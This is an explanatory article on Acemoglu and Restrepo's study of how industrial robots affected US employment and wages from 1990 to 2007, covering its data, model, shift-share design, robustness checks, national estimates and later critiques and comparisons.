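# Acemoglu and Restrepo's "Robots and Jobs": what industrial robots did to US employment and wages

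## How the study measures robots and exposure to them

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied how the spread of industrial robots affected US employment and wages between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment-to-population ratio (the share of the population with a job) by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42%.

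Daron Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Pascual Restrepo was at Boston University when the study came out. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) first appeared as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, with preferred national figures of 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.5% for wages. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020 has the lower figures given above and constructs the central variable differently.

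Both versions of "Robots and Jobs" compare commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work. The continental United States has 722 of them. Some had industries that adopted many robots after 1990, while others had industries that adopted hardly any. If robots reduced employment, it should have done worse in the first group.

### Counting the robots

The robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade body. The IFR defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose machine. A welding arm that could be reprogrammed to paint qualifies. The definition excludes software, and it excludes looms, elevators and conveyors because they have a single purpose or need a human operator. The counts also leave out "dedicated" robots, such as the storage and retrieval systems in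 automated warehouses, though Acemoglu and Restrepo conceded in 2017 that these might affect workers much as industrial robots do.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) surveys robot suppliers every year. The study uses IFR data from 1993 to 2014 for 50 countries, which make up about 90% of the world market. The data sort robots into 13 manufacturing industries and six broad industries outside manufacturing, such as mining and construction. In the 2020 version of the study, the car industry had 38% of all robots and electronics had 15%. The United States had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s, 0.7 in 2000 and 1.4 by the late 2000s. The headline result is given per "one more robot per thousand workers", which is roughly the entire American increase over the period. The 2017 version put the world stock at 1.5 to 1.75 million robots. By 2025 the total was five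 million, according to the IFR's September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge several limitations in these data. About 30% of robots are not classified by industry, so they allocated these to industries in the same proportions as the classified ones. The IFR gives no industry breakdown for the United States before 2004. It also reported North America as a single unit, which they consider a minor problem because the United States makes up more than 90% of that market. They excluded Japan on the IFR's advice because the Japanese data had undergone a major reclassification. Japanese figures before 2001 also included dedicated robots, according to *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022).

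Jurkat and colleagues point out further gaps in the data. Each robot counts as one unit whatever its size or quality, so a machine from 2019 counts the same as one from 1993. The IFR counts only sales on the open market, which excludes robots that manufacturers build for their own plants. The stock of robots is also an estimate. For every country but Japan, the IFR adds up the last 12 years of installations, assuming that each robot works perfectly for 12 years and is then retired. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's account of its own methods, mentions a pilot study from 2000 that suggested a service life nearer 15 years, while recent low-cost robots may last less than five. Müller also notes that before 2004 the North American figures covered only member companies of the regional trade association, a problem for a study that tracks American robots from 1993.

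An error that shrinks or inflates every industry's robot count by the same proportion changes the estimated effect per robot but not the ranking of places. Errors that differ between industries are more worrying. If robots in electronics improved faster than welding arms in car plants, a zone full of electronics factories received more automation than its robot count suggests. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that robots come in a handful of standard types and that prices are "fairly similar" across sectors, from about $44,000 to about $88,000. But the highest price is still twice the lowest, and the robot makes up only about a third of the cost of a working system.

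### What a robot does to the demand for labor

The study links robots to jobs with a model in which production consists of tasks. Each industry combines ordinary capital with a range of tasks, such as welding, painting, assembly and packing. The tasks are needed in fixed proportions, so extra painting cannot make up for a missing weld. Robots can do the tasks up to some threshold, and only people can do the rest. The threshold varies by industry but is the same across the country, so a car plant in Tennessee can buy the same robots as one in Michigan. An advance in robotics raises the threshold.

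The displacement effect is the loss of work that occurs when robots take over tasks people used to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has 100 tasks that each take the same amount of labor. Robots already do ten of them and now take over one more, so people do 89 tasks instead of 90. If output stays the same, the industry needs about 1.1% fewer workers.

But output may rise, and the resulting increase in demand for labor is the productivity effect. Firms switch to the robot because it is cheaper, so costs and prices fall and customers buy more. Firms then need more workers for the 89 remaining tasks, and as incomes rise, other industries hire too. The 2020 model includes two other effects. First, automating industries grow at the expense of others, which changes total labor demand if the automating industries are unusually labor-intensive. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found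 almost no correlation (0.1) between an industry's labor share in 1992 and its later use of robots. Second, people whose incomes rise may choose to work somewhat less.

Which effect wins depends largely on how much money the robot saves. The model has a term for this:

π = 1 − (cost of doing a task with a robot) / (cost of doing it with a worker)

If a task costs $20 by hand (again an invented figure), a robot that does it for $19 has a π of 0.05, and one that does it for $8 has a π of 0.6. Both displace the same worker, but the first saves only $1, so it barely lowers prices or raises demand, and almost nothing makes up for the lost work. The simplest case of the 2020 model is a closed local economy with no robots yet, where firms can buy robots at a fixed price and higher incomes do not reduce the supply of labor. Employment there falls if π is smaller than the share of ordinary capital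 in production and rises if π is larger. With a capital share of one third, the $19 robot reduces employment overall and the $8 robot raises it.

So the theory does not determine whether robots raise or lower employment and wages, but it does distinguish automation from ordinary investment. When a firm adds floor space or buys better hand tools, workers keep the same tasks and each produces more. In the model, such investment always raises wages and employment. Improving robots at tasks they already do also helps workers, because it lowers costs without displacing anyone new.

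The line between robots and other capital is less clear in a real factory than in the model. A conveyor belt took work from people who used to carry things, yet the model counts it as ordinary capital. This distinction comes from how Acemoglu and Restrepo set up the model, and it leads to a testable prediction that growth in other kinds of capital should not harm employment and wages the way robots do.

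### From robots to exposure

Nobody can observe the threshold directly, so the study needs a stand-in that it can compute from robot counts. This is the adjusted penetration of robots, APR for short. For an industry with M robots, L workers and output Y, where d means "change in",

APR = dM/L − (dY/Y) × (M/L)

The first term is the increase in robots per worker, and the second is the increase that the industry's growth alone would have caused. An industry that grows by a quarter with unchanged technology needs a quarter more robots, but those extra robots don't take over tasks from workers. In the model, the difference between the two terms is proportional to the displacement that new technology causes.

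A commuting zone's exposure to robots is then an average over its industries:

exposure = sum over all industries of (the industry's share of local employment at the start) × (the industry's APR)

In an example with invented numbers, an industry starts with 2 robots per thousand workers and adds 8 more per thousand while its output grows by 25%. Output growth alone would account for 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 of the added robots, so the APR is 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. Two commuting zones have jobs in this industry and in no other industry with robots. The first has 10% of its jobs there, so its exposure is 0.10 × 7.5 = 0.75 robots per thousand workers. The second has 2% of its jobs there, so its exposure is 0.02 × 7.5 = 0.15.

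The study regresses each commuting zone's change in employment or wages on its exposure to robots. The coefficient measures how much worse more exposed zones did than less exposed ones for each extra unit of exposure. This local effect leaves out benefits that zones share, such as cheaper cars, so the study also needs its model to estimate the national effects.

The output correction makes little difference in the data. There were so few robots in 1993 that the uncorrected rise in robots per worker accounts for 96% of the differences between industries in APR. Electronics is the exception, because it had many robots early and grew fast. The 2017 version had no such correction, and it measured European adoption by the 30th percentile of nine countries in each industry, whereas the 2020 version averages five countries. As a result, the two exposure variables are on different scales. The most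 exposed zones reach 4.87 robots per thousand workers on the 2017 map and between five and ten on the 2020 map. Regression coefficients from the two versions therefore cannot be compared without conversion.

Exposure is also a prediction, because there are no counts of robots by commuting zone. Two zones with the same industry mix get the same exposure even if every robot went to one of them. As a check, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at the location of robot integrators, the companies that install, program and maintain robots, and found more of them in more exposed zones. This gives the measure some support, but only indirectly, since it shows where robot-related businesses are rather than where the robots are.

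### Why Europe comes into it

American robot adoption is a poor natural experiment. Car makers might buy robots because their unions have pushed up wages, and higher wages could reduce employment even without robots. A recession in Detroit might also change both local employment and the car industry's investment plans. In either case, the estimate from a simple regression would include effects that robots didn't cause.

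To separate the effect of robots from other influences on US employment and wages, Acemoglu and Restrepo use an instrument, a variable that isolates the part of a cause unrelated to those other influences. They recompute exposure using the adjusted penetration of robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. A union dispute in Michigan does not make Danish or Italian factories buy robots. If the same industries adopt robots in both Europe and the United States, the most likely common cause is that robots got better at those industries' tasks.

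All five countries were ahead of the United States in robotics. In earlier work, the two economists attributed much of that lead to aging, since countries short of middle-aged production workers have more reason to develop robots. The American average closely followed the five countries' average but was about 20% lower. The main measure omits Germany because it was so far ahead of everyone else that its adoption might be a poor guide to what was coming to American plants. An appendix includes it. Norway and the United Kingdom lagged behind the United States, and Spain was ahead only in cars.

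The European data also cover earlier years, with robot counts by industry starting in 1993, while the American ones start only in 2004. In the 2017 version, Acemoglu and Restrepo scaled up the American increase from 2004 to 2007 to a 17-year equivalent, which assumes that the industries that bought robots in those three years had been the ones buying them all along.

The European measure uses each zone's industry mix in 1970, well before modern robotics, to capture longer-lasting specialization, while the American measure uses the mix in 1990. By 1990 some plants might already have replaced workers with early robots, which would build a link between exposure and employment into the measure. An industry might also have done unusually well or badly in a zone during the 1980s and then returned to normal, which could be mistaken for an effect of robots.

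Economists call this a shift-share, or Bartik, design because it combines industry-wide changes (the shifts) with each zone's mix of employment (the shares). It works only if zones that specialized in robot-adopting industries would otherwise have fared like similar zones that did not. European data cannot guarantee this, because the instrument would not filter out a shock that hit the same industry on both continents, such as import competition or another new technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore checked whether robot adoption was correlated with other industry trends. Within manufacturing, its correlation with the growth of Chinese imports is −0.39. Robots went mostly to industries that faced less of that competition, so leaving China out of the regression would tend to understate any harm from robots. Across all 19 industries the correlation is weakly positive at 0.15, and for imports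 from Mexico it is 0.31, which is more of a concern. A labor-saving technology that arrives together with robots is even harder to rule out. In 2017 they acknowledged that their estimates might then measure the combined effect of robots and whatever came with them.

*A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2025) describes two ways to justify a shift-share design. Either there are many shifts that are as good as random, or the local shares are unrelated to other causes of the outcome. The first justification, which the same three economists worked out in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018), requires a large number of industry shocks with none dominating. "Robots and Jobs" uses only nineteen industries, and one of them, car manufacturing, may dominate the shocks.

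Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exposure measure with Restrepo's code for *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, a study of disability claims between 2004 and 2016. The car industry accounted for about 72% of the weight in their estimate, and the 19 industries amounted to about two effective shocks. The exact figures do not apply to the original study, which used a different period and instrument, but the industries and the way the measure is built are the same.

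That leaves the second justification, which assumes that, after controlling for population, education, the overall share of manufacturing and similar factors, places that built cars in 1970 had no other reason to do worse than other places after 1990. Detroit's other problems may cast doubt on that assumption. But when Acemoglu and Restrepo excluded the car industry from their 2017 measure, about 68% of the variation in exposure between commuting zones remained.

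## What happened in the local labor markets most exposed to robots

Between 1990 and 2007, commuting zones with high exposure to robots lost jobs and wages relative to zones with low exposure. In the 2020 version of "Robots and Jobs", Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. The 2017 version had nearly the same local figures (0.37 points and 0.73%).

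Exposure to robots differs by roughly one robot per thousand workers between Omaha, at the 25th percentile, and Pittsburgh, at the 75th. The difference between West Palm Beach and Detroit, near the two ends of the range, is about nine robots per thousand workers.

To turn the employment estimate into jobs per robot, both quantities need the same base. Employment is a share of the whole population, while exposure counts robots per thousand workers. Since many people don't work, one robot per thousand workers is only about 0.6 robots per thousand people. So

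jobs lost per robot = 0.0039 / (0.6 / 1,000) ≈ 6.5

which Acemoglu and Restrepo give as "about six".

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume elsewhere in the study that a robot directly replaces about three people in the tasks it takes over. The other job losses come from lower local spending. A welder who loses a job stops eating out and puts off fixing the roof, so the restaurant and the roofer need fewer people. Manufacturing accounts for only about a third of the fall in employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that Chinese imports lowered the employment-to-population ratio by about one percentage point over the period, or 2.5 times as much as robots did.

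### Who lost

Within manufacturing, employment fell in the industries that use many robots, such as cars, plastics and chemicals, metals, electronics and food. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no significant effect on other manufacturing. Job losses were mainly among routine manual and blue-collar workers, including machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders. Employment also fell outside manufacturing, in construction, retail and personal services.

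Robots reduced men's employment more than women's. On the exposure measure built from European data, one more robot per thousand workers lowered men's employment ratio by 0.57 percentage points and women's by 0.34. Men lost mostly factory jobs, while women lost more jobs outside manufacturing, as one would expect if some of the job losses came from reduced local spending.

No group clearly gained. A few sectors, including health care and education, grew in some versions of the analysis, but the estimates were imprecise and unstable. Even people with a master's degree or a doctorate did not benefit, which surprised Acemoglu and Restrepo. They suggest that local services may have needed fewer of them, and that industrial robots, unlike computers, may not make highly educated workers more productive.

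The wage losses were in the bottom and middle of the distribution. Among workers without a college degree, wages fell significantly up to the 85th percentile, while among graduates they fell only below the 15th. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare wages within 250 groups defined by age, gender, education and race, so that the loss of low-paid jobs doesn't artificially raise the average.

About three-quarters of the people who no longer had jobs left the labor force, and the other quarter were unemployed. More people drew retirement and disability benefits. House prices and rents fell, but the evidence that people moved away was weak. Income from sources other than wages did not change significantly, perhaps because the owners of the firms that gained from robots often lived elsewhere.

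Di Giacomo and Lerch, in *Robots and Non-Participation*, also found that many people left the labor force. They estimate that each robot added between 1993 and 2014 pushed out four workers, with older workers leaving for good through early retirement or disability insurance. That is close to three-quarters of Acemoglu and Restrepo's six jobs, or about 4.5. But an earlier draft, Lerch's *Robots and Non-participation in the US* (2020), put the number at two, so the precise figure deserves little weight.

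### Checks on the result

The exposed zones might already have been in decline, so Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether exposure to robots after 1990 was related to changes in employment between 1970 and 1990. In their main specification, the relationship was almost exactly zero (0.006 points, with a standard error of 0.07). Exposure was not significantly related to earlier wage trends either.

That specification gives populous zones more weight. When all zones are weighted equally, the estimate for 1970–1990 is −0.22 points with a standard error of 0.15. This is not statistically different from zero, but it is about 40% as large as the equivalent estimate for the robot era, so some smaller zones may already have been declining. But controlling for each zone's earlier trend does not shrink the robot estimate, even with equal weights.

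The table gives results from several of their checks, as effects per unit of exposure measured with European data. These effects are about 15% larger than the headline estimates because one unit of European-based exposure corresponds to 1.15 units of American exposure.

| Version of the analysis, 1990–2007 | Employment ratio (percentage points) | Hourly wages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main specification | −0.45 | −0.88 |
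| Without the ten most exposed zones | −0.57 | −0.78 |
| Every zone counts equally | −0.52 | −0.93 |
| Controlling for the 1970–1990 trend | −0.45 | −0.91 |
| Controlling for growth in total capital | −0.44 | −0.82 |
| Controlling for growth in IT capital | −0.45 | −0.85 |

The employment result does not depend on the ten most exposed zones, which include Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw in Michigan. The estimate is larger when all ten are left out, although its standard error more than doubles, from 0.06 to 0.14.

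Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested their model's prediction that ordinary investment, unlike robots, should not harm workers. For the two rows on capital, they measured each zone's exposure to growth in IT capital and total capital the same way they measured its exposure to robots. Zones whose industries invested heavily in IT had about the same employment growth as other zones and somewhat higher wage growth, and the pattern for total capital was similar. This is good evidence that the robot measure doesn't simply pick out industries that were modernizing quickly.

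This evidence is less able to rule out the effect of a technology that arrives together with robots. In 2017 Acemoglu and Restrepo gave the example of firms that adopt new digital or monitoring technologies because they have bought robots. In that case the job losses would still be real, but each robot alone would account for fewer than six lost jobs.

The size of the estimated job loss depends partly on whether the analysis controls for the share of local jobs in light manufacturing (textiles, paper and printing). The main specification includes this control, and the employment estimates are about 30% smaller without it. There is a good reason to include it, because these industries used few robots but lost many jobs to imports and digital media. Omitting it makes the less exposed zones look worse and hides some of the harm from robots.

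When the period runs to 2014 instead of 2007, the employment effect shrinks from 0.39 to 0.25 percentage points, a reduction that Acemoglu and Restrepo round to 40%, while the wage effect grows from 0.77% to 1.13%. They suggest that wages in the exposed zones kept falling and that cheaper labor brought some of the jobs back. Over the longer period, each additional robot reduced employment by about four jobs rather than six. But about 50% more robots had been added by 2014 than by 2007, so the total job loss hardly changed.

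### How much depends on the car industry

In the 2020 version of the paper, differences in car employment explain 67% of the variation in exposure between commuting zones. A shift-share estimate is in effect a weighted average of the estimates each industry would give on its own, using what economists call Rotemberg weights. The car industry's weight is between 50% and 90%, depending on the specification. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their results may therefore be sensitive to anything else that happened to car-making areas at the time.

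Suppose carmakers moved production away from the places where they had built cars in 1970. Those places would have lost jobs even without robots, but because they also had high exposure, the estimated effect of robots would wrongly include those losses.

Acemoglu and Restrepo have some evidence against a general decline of the car industry. Output in the industries that adopted the most robots, including cars, grew by 2% to 4% a year between 1992 and 2007. Across industries, more robots went with higher output, lower employment, and a smaller share of income going to workers. We would expect this pattern from automation, whereas falling demand would have reduced output too. But national output can grow while production moves from one region to another, so this evidence does not rule out the example above.

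Their more direct test separates exposure to robots in the car industry from exposure to robots in other industries. With the full set of controls, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment ratio by 0.46 percentage points if the robot is in the car industry and by 0.37 if it is in another industry. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.42).

This test shows that the car industry alone did not produce the negative result. The estimate for other industries is more than three standard errors below zero, and a problem specific to car towns could not explain it. But the test cannot show that the two effects are equal. With a standard error of 0.117, the effect in other industries could plausibly lie between about −0.14 and −0.60, and the smaller loss is less than a third of the car estimate. The wage results are even less certain, because the wage estimate for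 other industries is no longer statistically different from zero when Acemoglu and Restrepo analyze the 1990s and the 2000s as separate periods with the same controls.

The dominance of one industry also makes it harder to say how precise the estimates are. A slump in car sales hits commuting zones in Michigan, Ohio and Kentucky at the same time, so the study's 722 zones are not 722 independent pieces of evidence. If a regression assumes they are independent, its standard errors are too small. The study's usual standard errors allow for correlation between zones in the same state, but not between zones in different states that have similar industries.

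Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore recalculated their standard errors with a method that Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel designed for this problem. The new standard errors did not differ systematically from the original ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this is because their controls for Chinese imports, manufacturing and routine jobs already accounted for the most important industry-wide shocks.

That is less reassuring because the method itself depends on having many unrelated industry shocks. Altindag and colleagues tried it in a study of disability claims that uses nearly the same instrument, and it gave standard errors far smaller than the usual ones. They took this as a sign that the method understated the uncertainty, so they kept the usual standard errors and listed the problem as a limitation. The margins of error in "Robots and Jobs" are probably too narrow as well, and nobody has a good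 way to estimate by how much.

### Do more robots eventually create jobs?

Sequeira, Garrido and Santos (2020), in *Robots are not always bad for employment and wages*, examined whether the harm fades or reverses at high levels of automation. They added the square of exposure to regressions on the original data, which allows the effect of each additional robot to change as exposure rises. In several versions, employment first fell with exposure and then rose. They argue that as robots get cheaper and wages rise, each new robot saves more money, until the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect.

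The evidence for an upturn is weak. In Sequeira and colleagues' basic 1990–2007 regressions, the curve turns upward at about eight robots per thousand workers, close to the highest exposure in the data, about nine. With the full set of controls, the squared term is no longer statistically significant, and the estimated effect of another robot stays negative even in the most exposed zone. The squared term also loses significance when they leave out the ten most exposed zones. Their regressions that use European adoption as an instrument show a significant curve for 1990–2007, but it turns upward only beyond the observed range. The data are at least consistent with each additional robot doing less harm at high exposure, but they do not show that robots created jobs.

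### What changed after 2007

Studies of later years found different effects. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, studied the same 722 commuting zones in five-year intervals between 2005 and 2016. Exposure to robots reduced employment in the earlier intervals and increased it in the later ones, and its effect on wages changed in the same way. Most of the change came from the car industry. Chung and Lee think that digitization and automation had begun to create new tasks there as well as raise productivity, and that the gains spread to suppliers and other local businesses.

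ITIF's *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16* (2023), a think tank's summary of the study, puts the gain at 13 to 16 jobs per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a loss less than half as large. The robots probably did not create all of these jobs. The American car industry nearly collapsed in 2008 and 2009 and then recovered, so car-making areas would have gained jobs during the recovery anyway.

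Altindag and colleagues found a similar reversal. From 2004 to 2016, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a small rise in the employment ratio, about 0.1 percentage points. The same increase in robots was associated with a fall of 0.19 points in 2004–2007, almost no change in 2007–2010, and rises of 0.14 and 0.20 points in the next two three-year periods. Employment rose most among people aged 55 to 64.

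Applications for disability insurance also fell, by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents for each additional robot per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo had found that exposed areas drew more disability benefits in 1990–2007. Altindag and colleagues think robots may have taken over physically demanding work that used to injure people, and that older workers close to applying may have found it easier to stay employed.

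Altindag and colleagues use the same measure of exposure, the rise in robots from 2004 to 2016, for all four of the shorter periods. Their employment estimates therefore show how the places most exposed by this measure fared in each period, not the effect of the robots installed in that period. A recovery in the car industry could explain the gains after 2010. But if the car industry's ups and downs explained everything, the worst losses should have come in 2007–2010, when the estimate is close to zero. The researchers found that the car cycle did not explain the fall in disability applications, but they did not report the same check for employment.

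The Century Foundation, a think tank, compared more than 250 metropolitan areas between 2009 and 2017, after the recession, and found no general harm from robots nationally. Some groups without a college degree did better where there were more robots. In Midwestern manufacturing, however, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a reduction of 3.5 percentage points in the employment ratio of young people with little education, and young Black workers fared worst. Employment in this group still rose during the period because the economy was growing strongly, but the foundation estimates that it would have risen more without the robots.

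None of this directly contradicts the original result. The main estimates of "Robots and Jobs" stop in 2007, and both Chung and Lee and Altindag and colleagues also find losses in the early part of their data. Acemoglu and Restrepo's own estimate for 1990–2014 shows a smaller employment effect, which is consistent with a loss that stopped growing after 2007. But the later studies do show that the estimate of six jobs lost per robot doesn't hold for every decade.

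If the recovery of car towns can make robots seem beneficial after 2010, the earlier troubles of those towns could have made robots seem harmful before 2007. The best evidence against this is that robots outside the car industry were also associated with job losses between 1990 and 2007, and that exposed commuting zones, at least the populous ones, showed no decline before 1990.

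## Whether local job losses add up to national ones

Comparing commuting zones cannot by itself give a national total, because the comparison leaves out anything that affects all zones equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two zones are the same size and only the first has industries that use robots. The robots reduce employment there by 1%, but they also make goods cheaper, and the extra spending raises employment by 0.4% in both zones. Employment then falls by 0.6% in the first zone and rises by 0.4% in the second. A regression would give a difference of one percentage point, although the two zones together lost only 0.1% of their jobs. If the shared gain were 0.6%, the difference would be the same, but total employment would have risen by 0.1%.

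The shared gains in "Robots and Jobs" include cheaper goods and the profits from robots, which go to owners across the country who spend the money where they live. Robots in one zone could also harm other zones. A plant that cuts its costs may take customers from a plant in another zone, and the losses there would make the exposed zone look better by comparison.

### Filling the gap with a model

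Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate the national effect with a model of trade between commuting zones. In the 2020 version, each zone produces goods it can sell anywhere in the country and services, such as haircuts and restaurant meals, it can sell only locally. All zones share a national pool of capital income.

Acemoglu and Restrepo took eight of their model's parameters from other research and basic statistics. They chose the other two so that the model reproduces the local losses of 0.39 percentage points in employment and 0.77% in wages. They then used the model to compute the effect on the whole country, including the gains that commuting zones share.

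Two of the eight assumptions are that a robot does a task for 30% less than a worker would cost and that it does the work of three people. The 30% figure is in line with evidence from the Boston Consulting Group. Support for the second number comes from 1980s engineering studies and popular reports, including a television channel's page on shipbuilding. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found that reasonable changes to either number made little difference to the national result.

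One of the two parameters Acemoglu and Restrepo solved for is how strongly people's willingness to work responds to pay. The fitted value implies that a 1% rise in real wages increases employment by about 6%. The response is this large because three-quarters of spending in the model goes to local services, whose prices fall along with local wages. A wage cut of 0.77% therefore reduces what a worker can buy by only about 0.2%, yet employment falls by about 1%. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider this response consistent with how wages and employment move in the short run, but in 2017 they had assumed a response of only about 2.3%.

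The other fitted parameter is how quickly robots become more expensive as a zone installs more of them. The local specialists who install robots are in short supply, so part of the saving goes to them instead of lowering prices. In the simplest version of the model, with robots at a fixed price, national employment rises only if robots save about a third of the cost of a task. With the fitted value, they must save about 63%, twice what Acemoglu and Restrepo assume.

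Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots reduced the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points between 1990 and 2007, and wages by 0.42%. The employment effect amounts to about 400,000 lost jobs, or 3.3 per robot. Adding up the local losses would have given 756,000 jobs, so the shared gains offset almost half. The same calculation for 1990–2014 gives a loss of 420,000 jobs, with a smaller employment effect per robot and a larger wage effect. They advise "greater caution" with the national figures than with the local ones, because the national figures depend on assumptions about how zones affect each other.

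### Why the estimate fell between 2017 and 2020

The 2017 version had a main national estimate and a low one. The table shows the effects of adding one robot per thousand workers.

| | 2017, main | 2017, low | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local employment effect used (percentage points) | −0.37 | −0.20 | −0.39 |
| National employment effect (percentage points) | −0.34 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| National wage effect | −0.5% | −0.25% | −0.42% |
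| Jobs lost per robot, nationally | 5.6 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Total jobs lost, 1990–2007 | 670,000 | 360,000 | 400,000 |
| Workers whose tasks one robot does | 6.5 (inferred) | 3.3 (inferred) | 3 (assumed) |

The main local estimate barely changed between the versions, so the drop from 5.6 jobs to 3.3 comes from changes to the model. The 2017 model had no local services and no shared income from capital, and zones traded everything they produced. It could explain the whole local loss only if each robot did the work of 6.5 people, and nearly all of that loss carried over to the national total. In the 2020 model, about two-thirds of the fall in an exposed zone's demand for labor comes from local services, because people who lose jobs or wages spend less. Robots replace fewer people directly, and the extra income from capital supports spending in every zone.

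Acemoglu and Restrepo had treated local spending more crudely in their low estimate. They counted only the jobs lost in the manufacturing industries that use many robots, and assumed that the fall in local spending had no effect on the national total. The 2020 estimate is much closer to this low estimate than to the main one.

The 2017 model also had a built-in answer to the question of whether robots reduce national employment. Its formula is

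national employment effect = (1 + η)/(1 + ε) × (π − 1)/γ × average exposure

Here η is how fast robots become more expensive as firms install more, ε is how much pay must rise to attract more workers, γ is a worker's productivity relative to a robot's, and π is the share of a task's cost that a robot saves. The first three cannot be negative, and π is less than 1 unless robots are free, so the result is always a loss, and the local estimates could affect only its size. The loss is unavoidable because the pay people require in the 2017 model rises in step with national income, so higher productivity does not draw more of them into work. The 2020 model makes this income effect very small, which allows robots to raise national employment if they save enough money. The 2020 loss is therefore better evidence than the 2017 loss, even though it is smaller.

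### The Economic Policy Institute's objections

Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens responded to the 2017 version that same year in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers. They accepted the local estimates as "high-quality" but rejected extrapolating from them to a national total.

Mishel and Bivens mainly object that the model assumes full employment at the start and end of the period. Jobs and wages then depend only on labor supply and demand, and a general shortage of spending cannot put anyone out of work. The model also assumes competitive labor markets. If robots mainly replaced union jobs, wages could fall because workers had lost bargaining power, and the model's explanation would be wrong. Mishel and Bivens point out that unemployment rose in the exposed zones, which should not happen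 in a market where everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one.

These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but they don't show that it is too high. The Economic Policy Institute acknowledges that dropping the full-employment assumption could make the losses larger. If robots shift income from workers to owners who save more of it, total spending falls, and more people lose their jobs unless the government or the central bank offsets the drop.

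Mishel and Bivens also argue that decades of automation have not produced steadily rising unemployment. This is strong evidence against mass joblessness, but much weaker evidence against a loss of the size Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated, which would be hard to distinguish from the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

Mishel and Bivens emphasize that the loss is small. Even the highest 2017 figure, 670,000 jobs over 17 years, comes to about 40,000 a year, or 2% of the net jobs the country was adding annually in the years before they wrote. By the same calculation, the 2020 estimate is about 24,000 a year. They also compare the 0.34-point loss with a 4.1-point fall between 2000 and 2016 in the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job. The comparison is loose because the 0.34 points refer to private-sector employment as a share of the whole population. But the total was certainly small, mainly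 because the country added only about 120,000 robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo also call the number of jobs lost so far "limited."

### Robots and Chinese imports

Mishel and Bivens were especially critical of the press. The *New York Times* had reported that the study added to evidence that automation was a bigger long-term threat to blue-collar jobs than trade. Yet in a footnote to the 2017 version, Acemoglu and Restrepo put the effect of Chinese imports at about three times that of robots. In the 2020 version they put it at 2.5 times, although the underlying estimates hardly changed.

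The Economic Policy Institute calculated that Chinese imports eliminated four times as many jobs as robots between 1999 and 2007, because most of the growth in those imports came in those years. The calculation assumes that robots spread at a steady pace, but according to the 2020 version of "Robots and Jobs", the United States added about 0.3 robots per thousand workers before 2000 and 0.7 afterwards. Allowing for the faster growth after 2000 lowers the ratio to about three.

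All these ratios compare local effects. The ratio between the national effects could differ, because cheap imports, like robots, lower prices across the country. Still, neither version of "Robots and Jobs" supports ranking robots above trade with China as a cause of job losses in this period.

### Offsetting gains in Germany and Japan

Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States, but a similar comparison there found no overall job loss. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) studied 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014, using robot adoption in other European countries as an instrument. Each additional robot was associated with a loss of about 1.7 manufacturing jobs and a gain of about two jobs elsewhere in the local economy. Most of the new jobs were in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security.

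The margin of error for the gain in services includes zero. The estimate for total employment is more informative. Even with the larger of the two standard errors that Dauth and colleagues report, the net effect lies between a loss of about four jobs per robot and a gain of about five. That range excludes the local loss of six jobs per robot that Acemoglu and Restrepo found in the United States.

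Germany's labor relations and car exports may explain the difference. Manufacturing losses were concentrated in regions with weaker unions, and plants often moved their existing workers to new tasks rather than dismissing them. They cut back on hiring young people, who started their careers in services instead. The gains in services came mainly from robots in the car industry. Germany exports many of its cars, so lower costs could bring in a lot of new customers.

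The German study also compares regions, so like the American one, it doesn't directly measure national effects. It does show that local services need not shrink when factories automate. Such services account for most of the local job loss in the 2020 model of the United States, so the American result may not carry over to other countries.

The result also depends on how employment is measured. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2019), in *Robot, Employment, and Population*, studied about 300 Japanese commuting zones between 2002 and 2017, focusing on robots with jointed arms. The employment-to-population ratio fell in zones with more of these robots, as it did in the United States. The number of people with jobs rose in these zones, but the ratio fell because the population grew even more, relative to other zones. If a town of 1,000 people with 500 jobs gains 20 jobs and 60 residents, its ratio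 falls from 50% to about 49% even though nobody has lost work.

Adachi and colleagues think that factory jobs helped keep shops, schools and hospitals open in places that would otherwise have lost people. This probably explains little of the American result, since there was only weak evidence that people in the US moved in response to robots. Still, migration can make local and national effects differ, because each resident a zone keeps or attracts means one fewer elsewhere.

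### Why firms that buy robots often grow

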